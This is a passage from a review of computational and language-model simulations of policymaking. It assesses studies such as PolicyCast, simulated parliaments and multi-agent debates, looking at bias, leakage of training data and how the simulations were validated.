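For instance, a guarantee against forced school mergers came from the N-VA manifesto. A target of spending 1.15 per cent of national income on education had no source, and the real agreement did not contain it. Van Mulders and colleagues therefore suggest using traceability to identify unreliable clauses before anyone knows the real outcome. This is sensible, and the difference between 47 and 75 per cent absent is large.

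The table is weaker evidence that the simulation reproduced the negotiation. The real negotiators presumably started from the same manifestos, so clauses copied from a manifesto would sometimes match the real agreement even without any talks. A useful comparison would be how often promises drawn at random from the three manifestos match the agreement. The researchers also measured only the share of simulated clauses that were in the real agreement, a kind of precision, and not recall, the share of the real agreement that the simulation found.

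To measure influence, the researchers gave a party three points for an unchanged clause, two for a weakened one and one for contributing to a combined clause. N-VA received 40 per cent of the points, CD&V 32 per cent and Open Vld 28 per cent. N-VA came first in all three simulations, but the design favoured it. The broker was the N-VA version of the model, which was told to be neutral and given figures for each party's voting power. The researchers chose this arrangement after an untrained broker had favoured the moderate parties.

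N-VA held half of the coalition's 70 seats, so its simulated influence was smaller than its share of seats. This is plausible because the coalition needed all three parties to keep its majority in the 124-seat parliament. However, no human experts checked the second model's labels, and the study did not test the separate effects of the retraining, the manifesto search and the choice of broker.

### Drift, political leanings and the choice of model

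The agents' tendency to agree is a well-known fault. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (2024), a simulated Republican and Democrat debated with a third agent that had no assigned party. When the third agent leaned to one side, reflecting the model's own bias, the partisan on the other side moved considerably towards its position. When it had no clear leaning, both partisans moved towards the middle. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), the Republican moved towards neutral but the Democrat did not. The bipartisan solutions in the simulated Senate committee could therefore result partly from the model's own tendencies.

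Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, asked whether agents change their minds because of what others say. They had groups of six simulated Korean citizens debate for three rounds, and between 35 and 50 per cent of the agents changed sides. They then repeated the exercise but showed each agent only its own earlier remarks. For five of the six language models tested, the final balance of opinion was nearly the same as in the debates.

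They also compared the agents with a real panel of South Korean citizens that discussed in 2017 whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. Among panel members who took a side, support for finishing them was 59.3 per cent before the final three-day session and 59.2 per cent after it. With all six models, the agents ended with a majority for stopping, even though every model could correctly state the panel's real recommendation when asked directly. Training-data leakage can inflate a model's score, but it does not guarantee that the model will simulate the real outcome.

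These agents played citizens, and legislators with party loyalties may behave differently. Still, the test included recent models such as GPT-6-sol, so the fault is not limited to older ones. Researchers who simulate a parliamentary debate could run the same check by hiding the other members' speeches. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) prevents drift by tying each simulated lawmaker's position to the real lawmaker's recorded vote. Only the shared statement that a mediator drafts can change. But researchers cannot use this design to explain how lawmakers change their minds.

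A model's political leaning affects simulated votes as well as debates. When Kreutner and colleagues gave Llama 3 70B no profile, it supported all but four of the 47 proposals, a voting record closest to those of the centre-left and liberal groups. With profiles, it predicted those groups' votes most accurately and the votes of parties at the edges least accurately. For instance, it predicted that the conservative ECR group would support several environmental proposals that the group opposed. When the researchers reversed the arguments in the speeches, simulated centrist members mostly kept their votes, while those on the far left and right changed theirs more often. A profile seems to constrain the model's votes less when it conflicts with the model's own leaning.

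*FlockVote* (2025), a simulation of American elections, lists two further problems from earlier research. Agents can answer differently when a prompt is reworded without changing its meaning, and even when the prompt is identical and researchers set the randomness to zero. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) recommends checking that a pattern appears in several families of models before treating it as a finding about society. Most of the effects in Onami and colleagues' parliament would fail that check.

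The reasons agents give for their votes can mislead too. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, asked six models to write the official justifications for 15 Romanian legislative proposals. The models did well on standard texts, such as laws that carry out EU directives, but invented plausible reasons for politically unusual proposals. Li and colleagues present their agents' explanations as a source of insight for political science, but Kreutner and colleagues warn that such text may badly misrepresent how the model reached its prediction.

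### Whether reproducing a theory confirms it

A language model's training data probably includes a good deal of political science, so simulated voters who abandon hopeless candidates may be reproducing a textbook account of strategic voting. This behavior could also come from the researchers' instructions, or from patterns the model learned from descriptions of real elections. Only the last would be evidence about voters, and it would be second-hand.

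Onami and colleagues tested one of these explanations by removing the warning about wasted votes and the statement about who was likely to win. The results changed little, so the instructions were not the main cause. When they shuffled the poll figures among the candidates, the votes of one model, Gemma 4, became less concentrated, so that model was responding to more than the size of the numbers. Neither test can separate textbook knowledge from patterns in real behaviour.

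Nobody can inspect the rule a language model follows to make sure that the simulation's result was not already in it, whereas anyone could read the rule in Schelling's model of segregation and see that it did not mention segregated districts.

*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) reports the related criticism that simulations which only replicate known behaviour reveal no new mechanism. Removing party discipline from a simulated parliament shows how the model responds to a different prompt. It can at most suggest how real legislators would respond, and that suggestion would still need to be tested.

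A fairer trial would use a case where two theories disagree and the evidence appeared after the models' training data ended. For example, before a parliament adopts a new voting rule, researchers could record what agents predict about it, along with a simple prediction based only on party, and later compare both with the actual votes. A 2026 study of AI policies used decisions made after the models' training data ended, but it tested forecasts rather than theories.

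## PolicyCast: predicting AI policy with language models

*Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) presents PolicyCast, a dataset and a set of simulations for testing whether language models can predict what happens to AI policies and whom they affect. PolicyCast draws on 1,260 AI policies and 711 published analyses from law firms, think tanks, news outlets and others. The policies include bills, regulations, executive orders and national strategies, and are mostly in English and skewed towards the United States.

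For each policy, the language model received a title and summary of at most 900 characters. A filter first removed phrases that would give away the result, such as "signed into law". In some tests the prompt also contained earlier events or profiles of the people and organizations involved. Le and colleagues meant the prompt to contain only evidence from before the decision and kept later evidence for scoring the answers. These steps do not control what the model learned in training.

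### Three predictions and four sources of labels

The models had to predict whether a bill would pass, which stakeholders a policy would materially affect, and whether each stakeholder would gain or lose. Only the first task is strictly about the policy process, and the other two are closer to policy analysis. Le and colleagues did not test whether knowing who would gain or lose helps predict passage.

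PolicyCast scored the second task, relevance, with the same F1 measure that Kreutner and colleagues used for the European Parliament. It scored the third, impact, with macro-F1, which weights the F1 scores for benefit and harm equally, so a program cannot score well by always giving the more common answer.

The correct answers, or labels, came from four sources:

- **Official records** show whether a bill passed.
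- **Researched cases** are effects on named organizations, which one annotator coded from the policy and later evidence. There were 402 in the first release, of which 228 recorded a clear benefit or harm.
- **Extracted labels** come from Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, which read the expert analyses of 206 policies and listed who was affected and how.
- **Mined labels** are mostly effects that a language model generated and the researchers kept if the supporting quotation appeared in the source. They used these only for training in the tests on named organizations.

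Two annotators labelled the same 90 pairs of an organization and a policy as benefit, harm, neutral or uncertain. They agreed on 65 pairs, or 72 per cent. Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance (about 31 per cent here), was 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement. When both chose benefit or harm, they agreed on 39 of 41 pairs. In 23 of their 25 disagreements, at least one annotator chose neutral or uncertain.

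The impact tests leave out neutral cases, so they cover the judgements people agree on most. But the agreement figures apply only to the researched cases, and most comparisons between models used other labels.

| Test | Size | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|
| 12 broad categories, such as "model developers" | 644 records, 1,331 impacts | A mixture of researched and automatic labels |
| 34 specific roles, such as "chipmakers" | 153 policies, 711 impacts | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
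| Named organizations, such as NVIDIA | 260 impacts on 109 organizations | Researched cases |
| Passage | 99 bills | Official records |

In the first three tests, the policies that the models had to judge dated from 2024 or later, and the training examples were older.

### A small trained model against larger ones

On the 12 broad categories, a small model with extra training, Qwen2.5-7B (about 7 billion parameters), beat much larger models that had only a prompt. Le and colleagues trained it with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and adds a small number of new ones, here about 40 million. They used 631 training examples for relevance and 1,060 for impact, and ran the training on a single graphics card.

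| Model | Relevance F1 | Impact macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with similar earlier policies in the prompt | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-72B with similar earlier policies in the prompt | 0.43 | 0.66 |

The large models did badly on relevance mainly because they named too many groups. Qwen2.5-72B found 90 per cent of the categories in the labels, but its F1 of 0.40 implies that only about a quarter of the categories it named were correct according to the labels. The trained model had seen hundreds of examples of how selective the labels are. An analyst who writes about a bill's effect on chipmakers may not mention universities, so some of the large models' apparent errors could be real effects that nobody wrote down. The trained model's advantage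 therefore comes partly from having learned what the labels tend to include.

The training and test sets also share six policy titles, such as those of reintroduced bills, and two descriptions. This overlap is probably too small to explain such a large gap, but Le and colleagues ran each condition only once.

The improvement was much smaller on named organizations, where the labels came from human research. Mean macro-F1 over five training runs rose from 0.61 to 0.67 with 192 researched examples, and to 0.69 when the team added 2,005 mined ones. With the mined examples alone, the mean was 0.62, and individual runs ranged from 0.45 to 0.70. About 95 per cent of the mined examples were labelled as benefits, which may be why the model learned so little about harm from them.

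### One prompt or many agents

The study's main test of simulation used the 34 specific roles. In the joint version, one prompt asked the model about all the roles at once. In the independent version, a separate agent played each role and judged only its own case. In the collaborative version, the agents then read one another's first answers and could revise their own once.

| | GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2.5-72B |
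|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance, joint | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Relevance, independent | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Relevance, collaborative | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Impact, joint | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Impact, independent | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Impact, collaborative | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The joint prompt beat the independent agents by 0.07 to 0.12 on impact and by 0.05 to 0.14 on relevance. A simple program that compared the text of a bill with descriptions of the roles scored 0.30 on relevance, better than all the versions with separate agents. Similarly, for European Union decisions, a weighted average did better than more elaborate bargaining models.

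Le and colleagues attribute the difference to context, because a model given all the stakeholders together can compare them. The difference in prompts could be another cause. The researchers asked the joint model for the view of "a neutral policy analyst", but told each separate agent to reason only from its own interests. The labels came from articles by analysts, so a model playing an analyst had an advantage. A fairer comparison would prompt the model as a neutral analyst about each role separately.

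Labelled examples helped more reliably than profiles of the actors. Adding 16 earlier cases with their correct labels to the prompt raised impact scores in eight of the nine combinations of model and method, by up to 0.07. Profiles of what each actor does, wants and fears had mixed effects. They improved GPT-3.5's scores, but DeepSeek-V3's fell from 0.61 to 0.45 with independent agents, then rose to 0.72 when the prompt also included the labelled cases. Many simulated parliaments rely on detailed profiles, and these results are a reason to test whether the profiles help.

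### Several rounds of conversation

More conversation did not consistently improve the predictions. On 20 policies, Qwen2.5-72B agents communicated for 20 rounds in one of three ways. Their impact score fell by 0.09 when they sent messages to chosen recipients, and by 0.04 when all agents saw each other's answers. The score stayed level when they debated their opponents, mainly because only 4 per cent of answers changed.

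In a larger test of targeted messages, on 151 policies, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 59 to 65 per cent over 20 rounds. This is weak evidence of better prediction, because the agents were moving towards the most common answer, and always giving that answer would be about 64 per cent accurate. Their macro-F1 rose only from 0.592 to 0.607, while Qwen2.5-72B's fell slightly.

These agents were all copies of one model and saw the same evidence, so they had little to learn from each other. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, had language models read one another's forecasts on 202 real questions and then revise their own. Groups of three different models reduced their error by about 4 per cent, while groups of three copies of the same model did not improve. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, found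 the same contrast when models estimated the number of discs in a jar and reviewed scientific papers. When groups of different models forecast football World Cup results, their forecasts after discussion were also better than the average of their separate forecasts.

Conversation also uses more computing than a single answer, which can make it look more useful than it is. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 23 small models on mathematics and general questions. Three agents debating for three rounds usually beat one agent but did no better than a majority vote among nine separate answers.

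In a small pilot, Le and colleagues gave each agent only the part of the policy that applied to it and asked for a one-line reason. Conversation then corrected three of 74 answers and made none of the others wrong. The pilot cannot show that private information helped, because so few answers changed and the request for reasons was added at the same time.

### Passage on 99 bills

For predictions of passage, Le and colleagues used 99 bills with known outcomes, of which 38 had passed and 61 had failed. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of passed bills and the share of failed bills that a method identifies correctly. A method that always predicted failure would be right for 62 per cent of the bills but have a balanced accuracy of only 0.50.

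| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| The bill's text | 0.80 |
| Only whether the bill is US federal | 0.86 |
| The bill's text and earlier events | 0.89 |
| Several agents and a final synthesis | 0.96 |

The second method uses only where a bill comes from. A rule that federal bills fail and all others pass would score 0.86 if, for example, it correctly identified 36 of the 38 passed bills and 47 of the 61 failed ones. The method works because Congress passes very few AI bills. Le and colleagues found 558 AI bills in Congress since 2015, and 14 of them became law. A language model given the bill's text did worse than this rule, even when the prompt included the federal success rate.

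The rule's high score depends on which bills are in the sample. States enacted only 136 of 1,136 AI bills in 2025, according to a count by the legislation tracker MultiState reported in an Institute for Family Studies memo (2026). On a test of those state bills and the 558 federal ones, with every bill not enacted counted as a failure, the rule would identify 136 of the 150 successes but only 544 of the 1,544 failures. Its balanced accuracy would fall to about 0.63. The 99 bills evidently include an unusually high share of successes from outside Congress.

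Giving the language model up to eight earlier events raised its score from 0.80 to 0.89. All of the gain came from the 36 per cent of bills for which the dataset had such events. The advantage over the simple rule is small. A lead of 0.03 amounts to two or three more correct answers on passed bills, which add 0.013 each, or about four more on failed bills, which add 0.008 each.

The choice of events may also reflect hindsight. Le and colleagues took the events from published analyses, and in a check of 50 policies, 229 of the events they kept cited analyses that appeared after the date of the bill. An event that happened before the decision may be on the list because a later writer, who knew the bill had passed, thought the event had led to its passage. A cleaner test would use only events that someone had written about before the vote.

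The score of 0.96 came from eight agents that discussed each bill for three rounds, after which a final prompt combined their views. However, 64 per cent of the bills predate the end of the models' training data, so that data may already have included many of the results. Le and colleagues also lack complete records of which models and bills they used in some of the passage tests. The rise from 0.89 to 0.96 therefore cannot be attributed to the agents' discussion, and Le and colleagues do not present any of the passage scores as a fully controlled forecast.

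### The replay of 121 proposals

In another part of the study, agents proposed joint actions to one another, and the recipients accepted, rejected or countered them. To test whether the arguments in these proposals had any effect, Le and colleagues took 121 cases in which a DeepSeek-V3 agent had accepted a proposal, returned the agent to its earlier state, and changed one part of the prompt. GPT-4o mini, which was not told which prompt the agent had received, judged whether the agent then took the proposed action.

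| What the recipient saw | Took the action |
|---|---|
| No proposal | 5.8% |
| The partner's full pitch | 35.5% |
| The action listed as an available option, with no argument | 40.5% |

A second run with no proposal also gave 5.8 per cent, so random variation between runs does not explain the differences. Le and colleagues found that agents were six times as likely to act after a pitch than with no proposal, but this does not by itself show persuasion, because listing the action worked at least as well. The pitch did 5 percentage points worse than the list, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 12.8 points worse to 2.5 points better. The recipients had accepted all of these proposals in the original simulation, which should if anything have favoured the pitch.

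The 5.8 per cent is low partly because an agent without a proposal had to think of that particular action by itself. Presenting an option matters in real politics too, where Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs succeed partly by having a proposal ready when a policy window opens. But ministers and lobbyists usually know the main options already. The jump from 5.8 to 40.5 per cent is therefore better evidence of how a language model responds to its prompt than of how officials respond to a proposal.

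When one agent makes a case and another then acts on it, the transcript is therefore weak evidence that the argument worked. Researchers studying persuasion should also run a version that mentions the same option without the argument, and count only the difference between the two versions as the argument's effect. Even that difference may not come from good reasons. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) found that language model agents often treat longer messages as more convincing, and that much of the persuasive gain comes from length and repetition. The replay used one model and one kind of task, so other models may respond more to arguments.

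The agents' accounts of persuasion were also unreliable. Le and colleagues simulated arguments over the October 2022 American controls on semiconductor exports, in three runs of ten rounds each. No agent changed its official stance in any run. In the run with Qwen2.5-72B, agents still reported 13 changes of position, 12 of which repeated their existing stance, "expand".

### NVIDIA and Microsoft

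Agents can form coalitions that look convincing but are wrong. Le and colleagues had the small trained model play organizations affected by 15 policies. It produced 74 proposals, and in seven cases two organizations chose each other as partners. In one of these, the simulated NVIDIA and Microsoft proposed to work together on computing for the National AI Research Resource, an American programme that gives researchers access to computers, data and software.

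NVIDIA and Microsoft both supported the programme's pilot in 2024, but not in partnership with each other. NVIDIA committed $30 million in technology over two years, and Microsoft offered $20 million in credits for its Azure cloud service. Le and colleagues found six separate company commitments in the records, including these two. The National Science Foundation describes the programme as a coalition of federal agencies and outside contributors that it leads.

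The simulation therefore identified two real participants but got their relationship wrong. This error matters in policy process research because two companies that have agreed on a joint plan may lobby together, while two that answered the same government request may have nothing else in common. The agents' choice of each other does not make the result more reliable, because the same model played both and could make the same mistake twice.

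Coalitions also changed with the prompt. Under the default prompt in the export control case, none of the 77 coalitions linked American and Chinese actors. When the prompt asked agents to include a partner from the opposing bloc, 37 of 72 coalitions did. Neither figure can be used to estimate how likely such cooperation was.

### Older models and what they already knew

The three main models in the study were old by September 2026. GPT-3.5's training data ended in 2021, and DeepSeek-V3's and Qwen2.5-72B's in about 2024. AI forecasting has improved a great deal since those models appeared. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported no statistically significant difference between several AI systems and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. That comparison relies on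 human forecasts from 2024. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, describes a more recent contest in which ten professional forecasters outperformed a team of the ten best AI systems, but not by a statistically significant margin.

Many of the best systems search for current information and combine several models. They might predict passage much better than the models in PolicyCast, and the small trained model might have a smaller advantage over them, or none.

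One advantage of older models is that their training data should contain less about the test policies. Only GPT-3.5's stated training period ended clearly before 2024, when the test policies begin. Yet when Le and colleagues asked it six questions about events from 2023 onwards, four of its answers included terms specific to the real outcome, and five did when they repeated the test. Some answers may have matched by chance, but the results make it harder to rely on the stated end date of GPT-3.5's training.

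Researchers could avoid this problem by testing newer models on decisions that nobody has made yet. Of the 1,233 policies whose status Le and colleagues checked, 792 were still pending.

### Simulating the effects of AI policies

*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) also used language models, but to compare AI policies by their likely effects instead of their chances of adoption. The researchers looked for combinations of measures against three harms from AI in the news media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Members of the public had suggested the measures, such as labels on AI-generated articles. The 31 measures against political manipulation can be combined in more than two billion ways.

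To judge each combination of measures, a language model rewrote short stories set in 2029 as if the measures had become law. It then rated how severe and widespread the harm was in the old and new versions. Barnett and colleagues had adjusted its prompt to match human ratings, and its severity scores correlated at 0.79 with those of a test group of 109 people. Each combination's score was the reduction in harm, minus the researchers' judgment of the cost, plus the measures' popularity with the public. A genetic algorithm, similar to the one Golub used to find power scores, searched for the highest-scoring combinations.

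The results depended heavily on the weights. When all three factors counted equally, the algorithm chose one or two cheap and popular measures. When only harm mattered, it chose 11 on average, often including some that the researchers considered illegal or technically impossible.

The equal-weight combinations, which contained one or two measures, lowered the severity rating by 1.28 points on a five-point scale, compared with 1.76 for the lists of 11. It seems unlikely that so few measures would achieve almost three-quarters of the effect of the full lists. The model may write a milder story whenever the prompt mentions any new law. Barnett and colleagues say that their scores represent perceived rather than actual harm, and recommend the method only for choosing which options to study further.

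Researchers can check PolicyCast's passage predictions against official records, but can't yet check the stories about 2029 from Barnett and colleagues' method. That method also doesn't model a legislature. A policy combination could be inexpensive, popular and apparently effective, and still have little chance of passing in a Congress that has enacted 14 of 558 AI bills.

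## How the models compare and what has been tested

The table compares eight models of how policies come about. The fourth column gives the purpose that the evidence best supports, which is not always the one the modellers intended.

| Model | What it simulates | Source of inputs | Purpose | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garbage can, 1972 | Choices and problems in a loosely run organization | The authors' assumptions | Illustration | Reruns, rebuilt versions and a laboratory experiment | The code made agents move together; five of eight conclusions held in one rebuilt version |
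| Budget threshold, 2005 | A government's response to pressure | Random signals and chosen thresholds | Explanation | Shape of US budget changes, 1947–2003 | Fat tails, but thinner than the real ones |
| Compromise model, 2006 test | Decisions on 162 EU issues | Expert interviews and voting rules | Prediction | Past decisions, against other models and a plain average | Beat most rivals, but not the plain average |
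| Co-evolving network, 2022 | Opinions, contacts and political capital | The authors' assumptions | Exploration | None against data | Coalitions formed, but sudden change needed an outside shock |
| Climate–social model, 2022 | Opinion, climate policy and emissions | Surveys, published estimates and assumed ranges | Exploration | Fit to past surveys and carbon prices; comparison with Paris pledges | Most common path close to the pledges |
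| European Parliament simulation, 2025 | 47 votes by 710 members | Profiles, speeches and a language model's training | Prediction | Real votes, against one guess per political group | F1 of 0.79, against 0.76 |
| PoliticalSim, 2026 | Elections, lobbying and 100 fictional bills | Invented payoffs and four language models | Exploration | Known patterns and seven real elections | Some patterns matched; effects varied with the language model |
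| PolicyCast, 2026 | Passage and effects of AI policies | Public records and expert analyses | Prediction | 99 bills, against a rule that used only their origin | Lost to the rule with the text alone, narrowly beat it with earlier events added |

### Four purposes

A model can serve one purpose well and be useless for another. Four purposes are common in this field:

- **Prediction** means anticipating something the modeller does not yet know, accurately enough to be useful. The model need not contain any account of why things happen.
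- **Explanation** means showing how a set of plausible mechanisms could have led to an outcome that researchers have observed.
- **Exploration** means finding out how a set of mechanisms behaves in general, by varying the settings and trying to refute one's own ideas about the program. It needs no data.
- **Illustration** means making an idea clear with a worked example. One example can refute a general claim, as Schelling's model of segregation did, but it gives no idea of how often the same thing happens in the world.

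The compromise model, the European Parliament simulation and PolicyCast are meant to predict outcomes, although the researchers could already look up those outcomes when they ran the tests. The threshold simulation offers one possible explanation of the shape of budget changes. The network model is an exploration, which is roughly how the researchers presented it. PoliticalSim works best as an exploration of how language models behave when prompted to act as legislators, since the researchers invented its bills and payoffs. Cohen and colleagues wanted to explain how universities decide, but their program is now more useful as an illustration of an organization in which people and problems keep moving together from one decision to another.

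Edmonds and Gershenson point out that a model can be exact about what follows from its assumptions but still leave open what its parts refer to in the world. Any program is exact in the first sense, so two people who run it can get the same result. But the network model, for example, has a precise formula for political capital and no procedure for measuring a real minister's capability. Edmonds and Gershenson compare such models to analogies, which can inform people's thinking but cannot give reliable forecasts or explanations.

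### Two ways to misread a result

The compromise model's weighted average can come close to the outcome of an EU negotiation even when many negotiators never move towards it, as Arregui and colleagues found. The model's accuracy therefore doesn't show that negotiators split their differences. A diplomat who took the formula as a description of bargaining might concede early, expecting everyone else to do the same, and get nothing in return.

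Readers may mistake the climate model's exploration of possible outcomes for a prediction. An engineer designing a sea wall might treat the share of runs that end above 3°C as the chance of that much warming, although the share depends on the ranges the team chose. Readers are not entirely to blame, because Moore wanted to use the model to give likelihoods to people who plan for adaptation.

Governments encourage the same mistake. Edmonds and Gershenson observe that policymakers often ask for a prediction, "however rough", instead of settling for a better understanding of what is happening. They reply that anyone who really wanted a prediction on those terms would accept a random one disguised as a complicated program.

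### From matching a pattern to predicting in advance

Matching a known pattern is the weakest of the tests in the table, because different mechanisms can produce the same pattern. The test is harder to pass when one model has to match several patterns at once. If a wrong model has an even chance of matching each of four unrelated patterns, it has one chance in 16 of matching them all. A budget model could be tested against at least three patterns: fat tails, fatter tails in institutions where decisions are harder to make, and large increases that continue the following year. The threshold simulation matches the first two but not the third.

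Fitting past data is a better test only when the model has few adjustable numbers relative to the number of cases. Golub's search for power scores had too many adjustable numbers for the smallest group of issues.

A stronger test is whether a model predicts decisions that were not used to build it better than a simple rule does. The comparison matters because a high score may only mean that the decisions were easy to predict. The compromise model failed this test, and the European Parliament simulation and PolicyCast passed it narrowly at best.

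Even this test can mislead if the researcher can see the answers. Suppose someone tries 20 prompts on 100 bills, and each prompt would be right 80 per cent of the time in the long run. If the prompts make their errors independently, the best of them will typically score about 87 per cent by luck. A researcher who reports only that prompt will seem to have found a better method. Small samples also make it hard to tell whether one method is better than another. If two methods disagree about ten of the 100 bills, and one is right about eight of those ten, equally accurate methods would produce a split at least that uneven about 11 per cent of the time. They would produce a split of at least nine to one about 2 per cent of the time.

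Publishing predictions before the decisions are made removes most of these problems, because nobody can adjust the prompt to fit the outcome, and knowing the outcome can't distort anyone's memory of a negotiator's position. None of the tests in the table used predictions published in advance. The CIA's use of the challenge model may come closest, though its accuracy figures are hard to interpret. The climate model's paths are also on record, so people can compare them with emissions for decades. But its five clusters cover so many outcomes that emissions before 2030 are unlikely to contradict all of them.

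### The review of generative-agent studies

Many simulations with language models have faced weaker tests than these. In *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed studies that used several interacting agents, driven by language models, to reproduce human social behaviour. They found 209 papers by searching Scopus in March 2025, followed up the reference lists of the relevant ones, and kept the 35 studies that met their criteria. One person classified all the studies, which Larooij and Törnberg acknowledge as a limitation.

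Fifteen of the 35 studies relied only on subjective assessments of whether the simulation was plausible. The judges in such assessments were often the researchers or paid online workers, and sometimes another language model. About half the studies made some objective comparison with outside evidence. Most studies reported a single run, which Larooij and Törnberg compare to drawing general conclusions from one case study.

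The review usually counts comparisons with well-known social patterns as "subjective", so some of the 15 studies tested more than whether the agents seemed believable. PoliticalSim's matches with ideas from political science would probably count as subjective too. The share of weak tests may be different in newer work on legislatures, because the review predates most of the simulated parliaments and many of its 35 studies are about social media, virtual towns or economic games.

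Larooij and Törnberg found that even objective tests often measured the wrong thing. Several researchers who simulated social media compared the style of generated and real posts. Studies of how a platform's algorithm affects its users should instead compare behaviour, such as what people share and whom they connect with. By the same reasoning, authentic-sounding speeches in a simulated parliament are no evidence that its votes are accurate.

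Their minimum standard for a good test has three parts:

- The test concerns the mechanism or outcome that the researchers want to learn about.
- The evidence comes from human data or from experiments registered in advance, and not only from an impression of realism.
- The researchers report several runs and, where feasible, vary the most important settings.

The European Parliament simulation meets most of this standard. Kreutner and colleagues scored its predicted votes against real ones, and also tried other models and reversed speeches. Le and colleagues scored their predictions of passage against official records, but did not repeat all their tests.

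Cost is one reason researchers skip repeated runs. Larooij and Törnberg give an example in which 100 agents each interact ten times per step for 100 steps. Each run takes 100,000 calls to the language model, which cost $5 at the lowest OpenAI price in June 2025. Testing every combination of ten values for two settings, with ten repetitions of each, takes 1,000 runs and costs $5,000. With a more capable model, the price was $100 per run. The article gives the total for that model as half a million dollars, but 1,000 runs at $100 each come to $100,000. Either total is far more than the same experiment would cost with a conventional agent-based model.

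### Rules, preferences, decisions and code

Handwritten rules are easier to check than the workings of a language model, but that helps only if someone reads them, as the garbage can program showed. With a language model, researchers have to experiment by changing the input, for instance by swapping legislators' names or removing the argument from a proposal. These experiments can show what a model responds to, but each answers only a narrow question.

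Even handwritten rules are hard to check when the code is missing, as with the challenge model, or when the published descriptions conflict, as with the threshold simulation. To repeat a simulation that uses a language model, other researchers need the code, the exact prompts and the same version of the language model. They may be unable to repeat the work if a company withdraws that version.

The models also differ in whether preferences can change. In the compromise model, each actor's position is fixed, while actors in the challenge model, the network model and most simulated debates can change their minds. These changes are among the least tested parts of the field, because testing them requires records of what the same actors wanted at different times. Arregui and colleagues had such records, and found that assuming nobody would change position worked better than any of the bargaining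 models. Models with changing preferences may still be right about some negotiations, but the changes they predict need to be checked against those that happen.

The number of decisions limits what a test can show. A researcher can score a bargaining model on 162 issues, or a simulated parliament on thousands of individual votes. Those votes are not independent evidence, because a method that misjudges a party's position on a bill will mispredict most of its members' votes. The number of proposals in the European Parliament test, 47, is therefore a better measure of the test's size than the number of votes.

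### Simple models and missing institutions

Simple models are easier to test because fewer things can have caused the result. Larooij and Törnberg describe two ways agent-based models have contributed to social science. Some modellers check a realistic model closely against data, while others build one simple enough for readers to see why its result occurs. Larooij and Törnberg argue that language-model agents currently do neither well, because the agents are too complicated to be clear thought experiments and researchers have not tied them closely enough to evidence. They suggest that such simulations may be most useful for trying out ideas early on.

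Simple models can be criticised for omitting much of what makes up a government. The network model has no votes or laws, for example, and the climate model has no elections. Edmonds and Gershenson doubt that a modeller can always solve this by starting with the simplest model and adding one process at a time, because processes interact. A population that is both disaffected and on Twitter may behave very differently from one that is only disaffected or only on Twitter. PoliticalSim includes more institutions than any other model in the table, but the same difficulty applies to it. Its five removable parts can be combined in 32 ways, and Onami and colleagues tested six of them: the full parliament and five versions, each with one part missing.

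In the tests on EU decisions, models built on the formal rules predicted nearly as well as the compromise model only when researchers assumed that every government would find failure very damaging. This suggests that a voting rule is of little use in a model unless the modeller also knows what happens when the vote fails. The simple model therefore remains the better starting point for prediction, and a modeller who adds an institution should show that it improves predictions of new decisions. Simplicity matters less when the aim is explanation, because a model without elections cannot show what elections do. Edmonds and Gershenson suggest combining several related models that make different compromises, though they warn that this takes extra work.

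### Models inside government

According to Edmonds and Gershenson, policymakers care most about whether a model's results match reality, and then about whether the model is general and easy to explain. Modellers value exact formal language, but this is more of a problem for policymakers because it makes the model opaque and takes it partly out of their control.

Gilbert, Ahrweiler and colleagues (2018), in *Computational Modelling of Public Policy*, draw on models they helped to build to describe what happens when officials have to use a simulation. The models mostly simulate the effects of policies, not how governments adopt them.

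British studies of foot and mouth disease show how the right amount of detail in a model can change with the question and the available data. After an outbreak in 2001, the government banned farms from moving livestock for 20 days after any animal arrived, which farmers found very difficult. In September 2002 the environment ministry commissioned a study of the ban's costs and benefits. The modellers had only a few months and little data on animal movements. They built a deliberately simple model, Silent Spread, working with experts and the livestock industry throughout. In the model, the time taken to detect the disease affected the size of an outbreak much more than the length of the ban did. The government cut the ban to six days, on condition that the industry made certain commitments. The ministry later needed to compare ways of controlling an outbreak, so it commissioned Exodis, a detailed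 model in which every farm is an agent.

Work on INFSO-SKIN, a model of European research funding, went less smoothly. The European Commission used its results in designing Horizon 2020, a programme worth about €77 billion. But the officials who commissioned the model met the modellers only at the beginning, middle and end, and some of them were replaced during the project. By the end, the officials had a rather poor understanding of what the model could do. They also wanted it to produce policy recommendations, while the modellers thought they should only test options that the officials proposed.

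Gilbert and colleagues conclude that building a model is often more valuable than the numbers it produces. Much of the effort in their work on licences to take water from English rivers went into figures for an official impact assessment, but the greater benefit came from having to state the proposed reforms precisely enough to program them. This exposed many unexpected and often unwelcome effects. They also argue that a lack of data should not stop people from modelling, because experts and users can examine the assumptions together.

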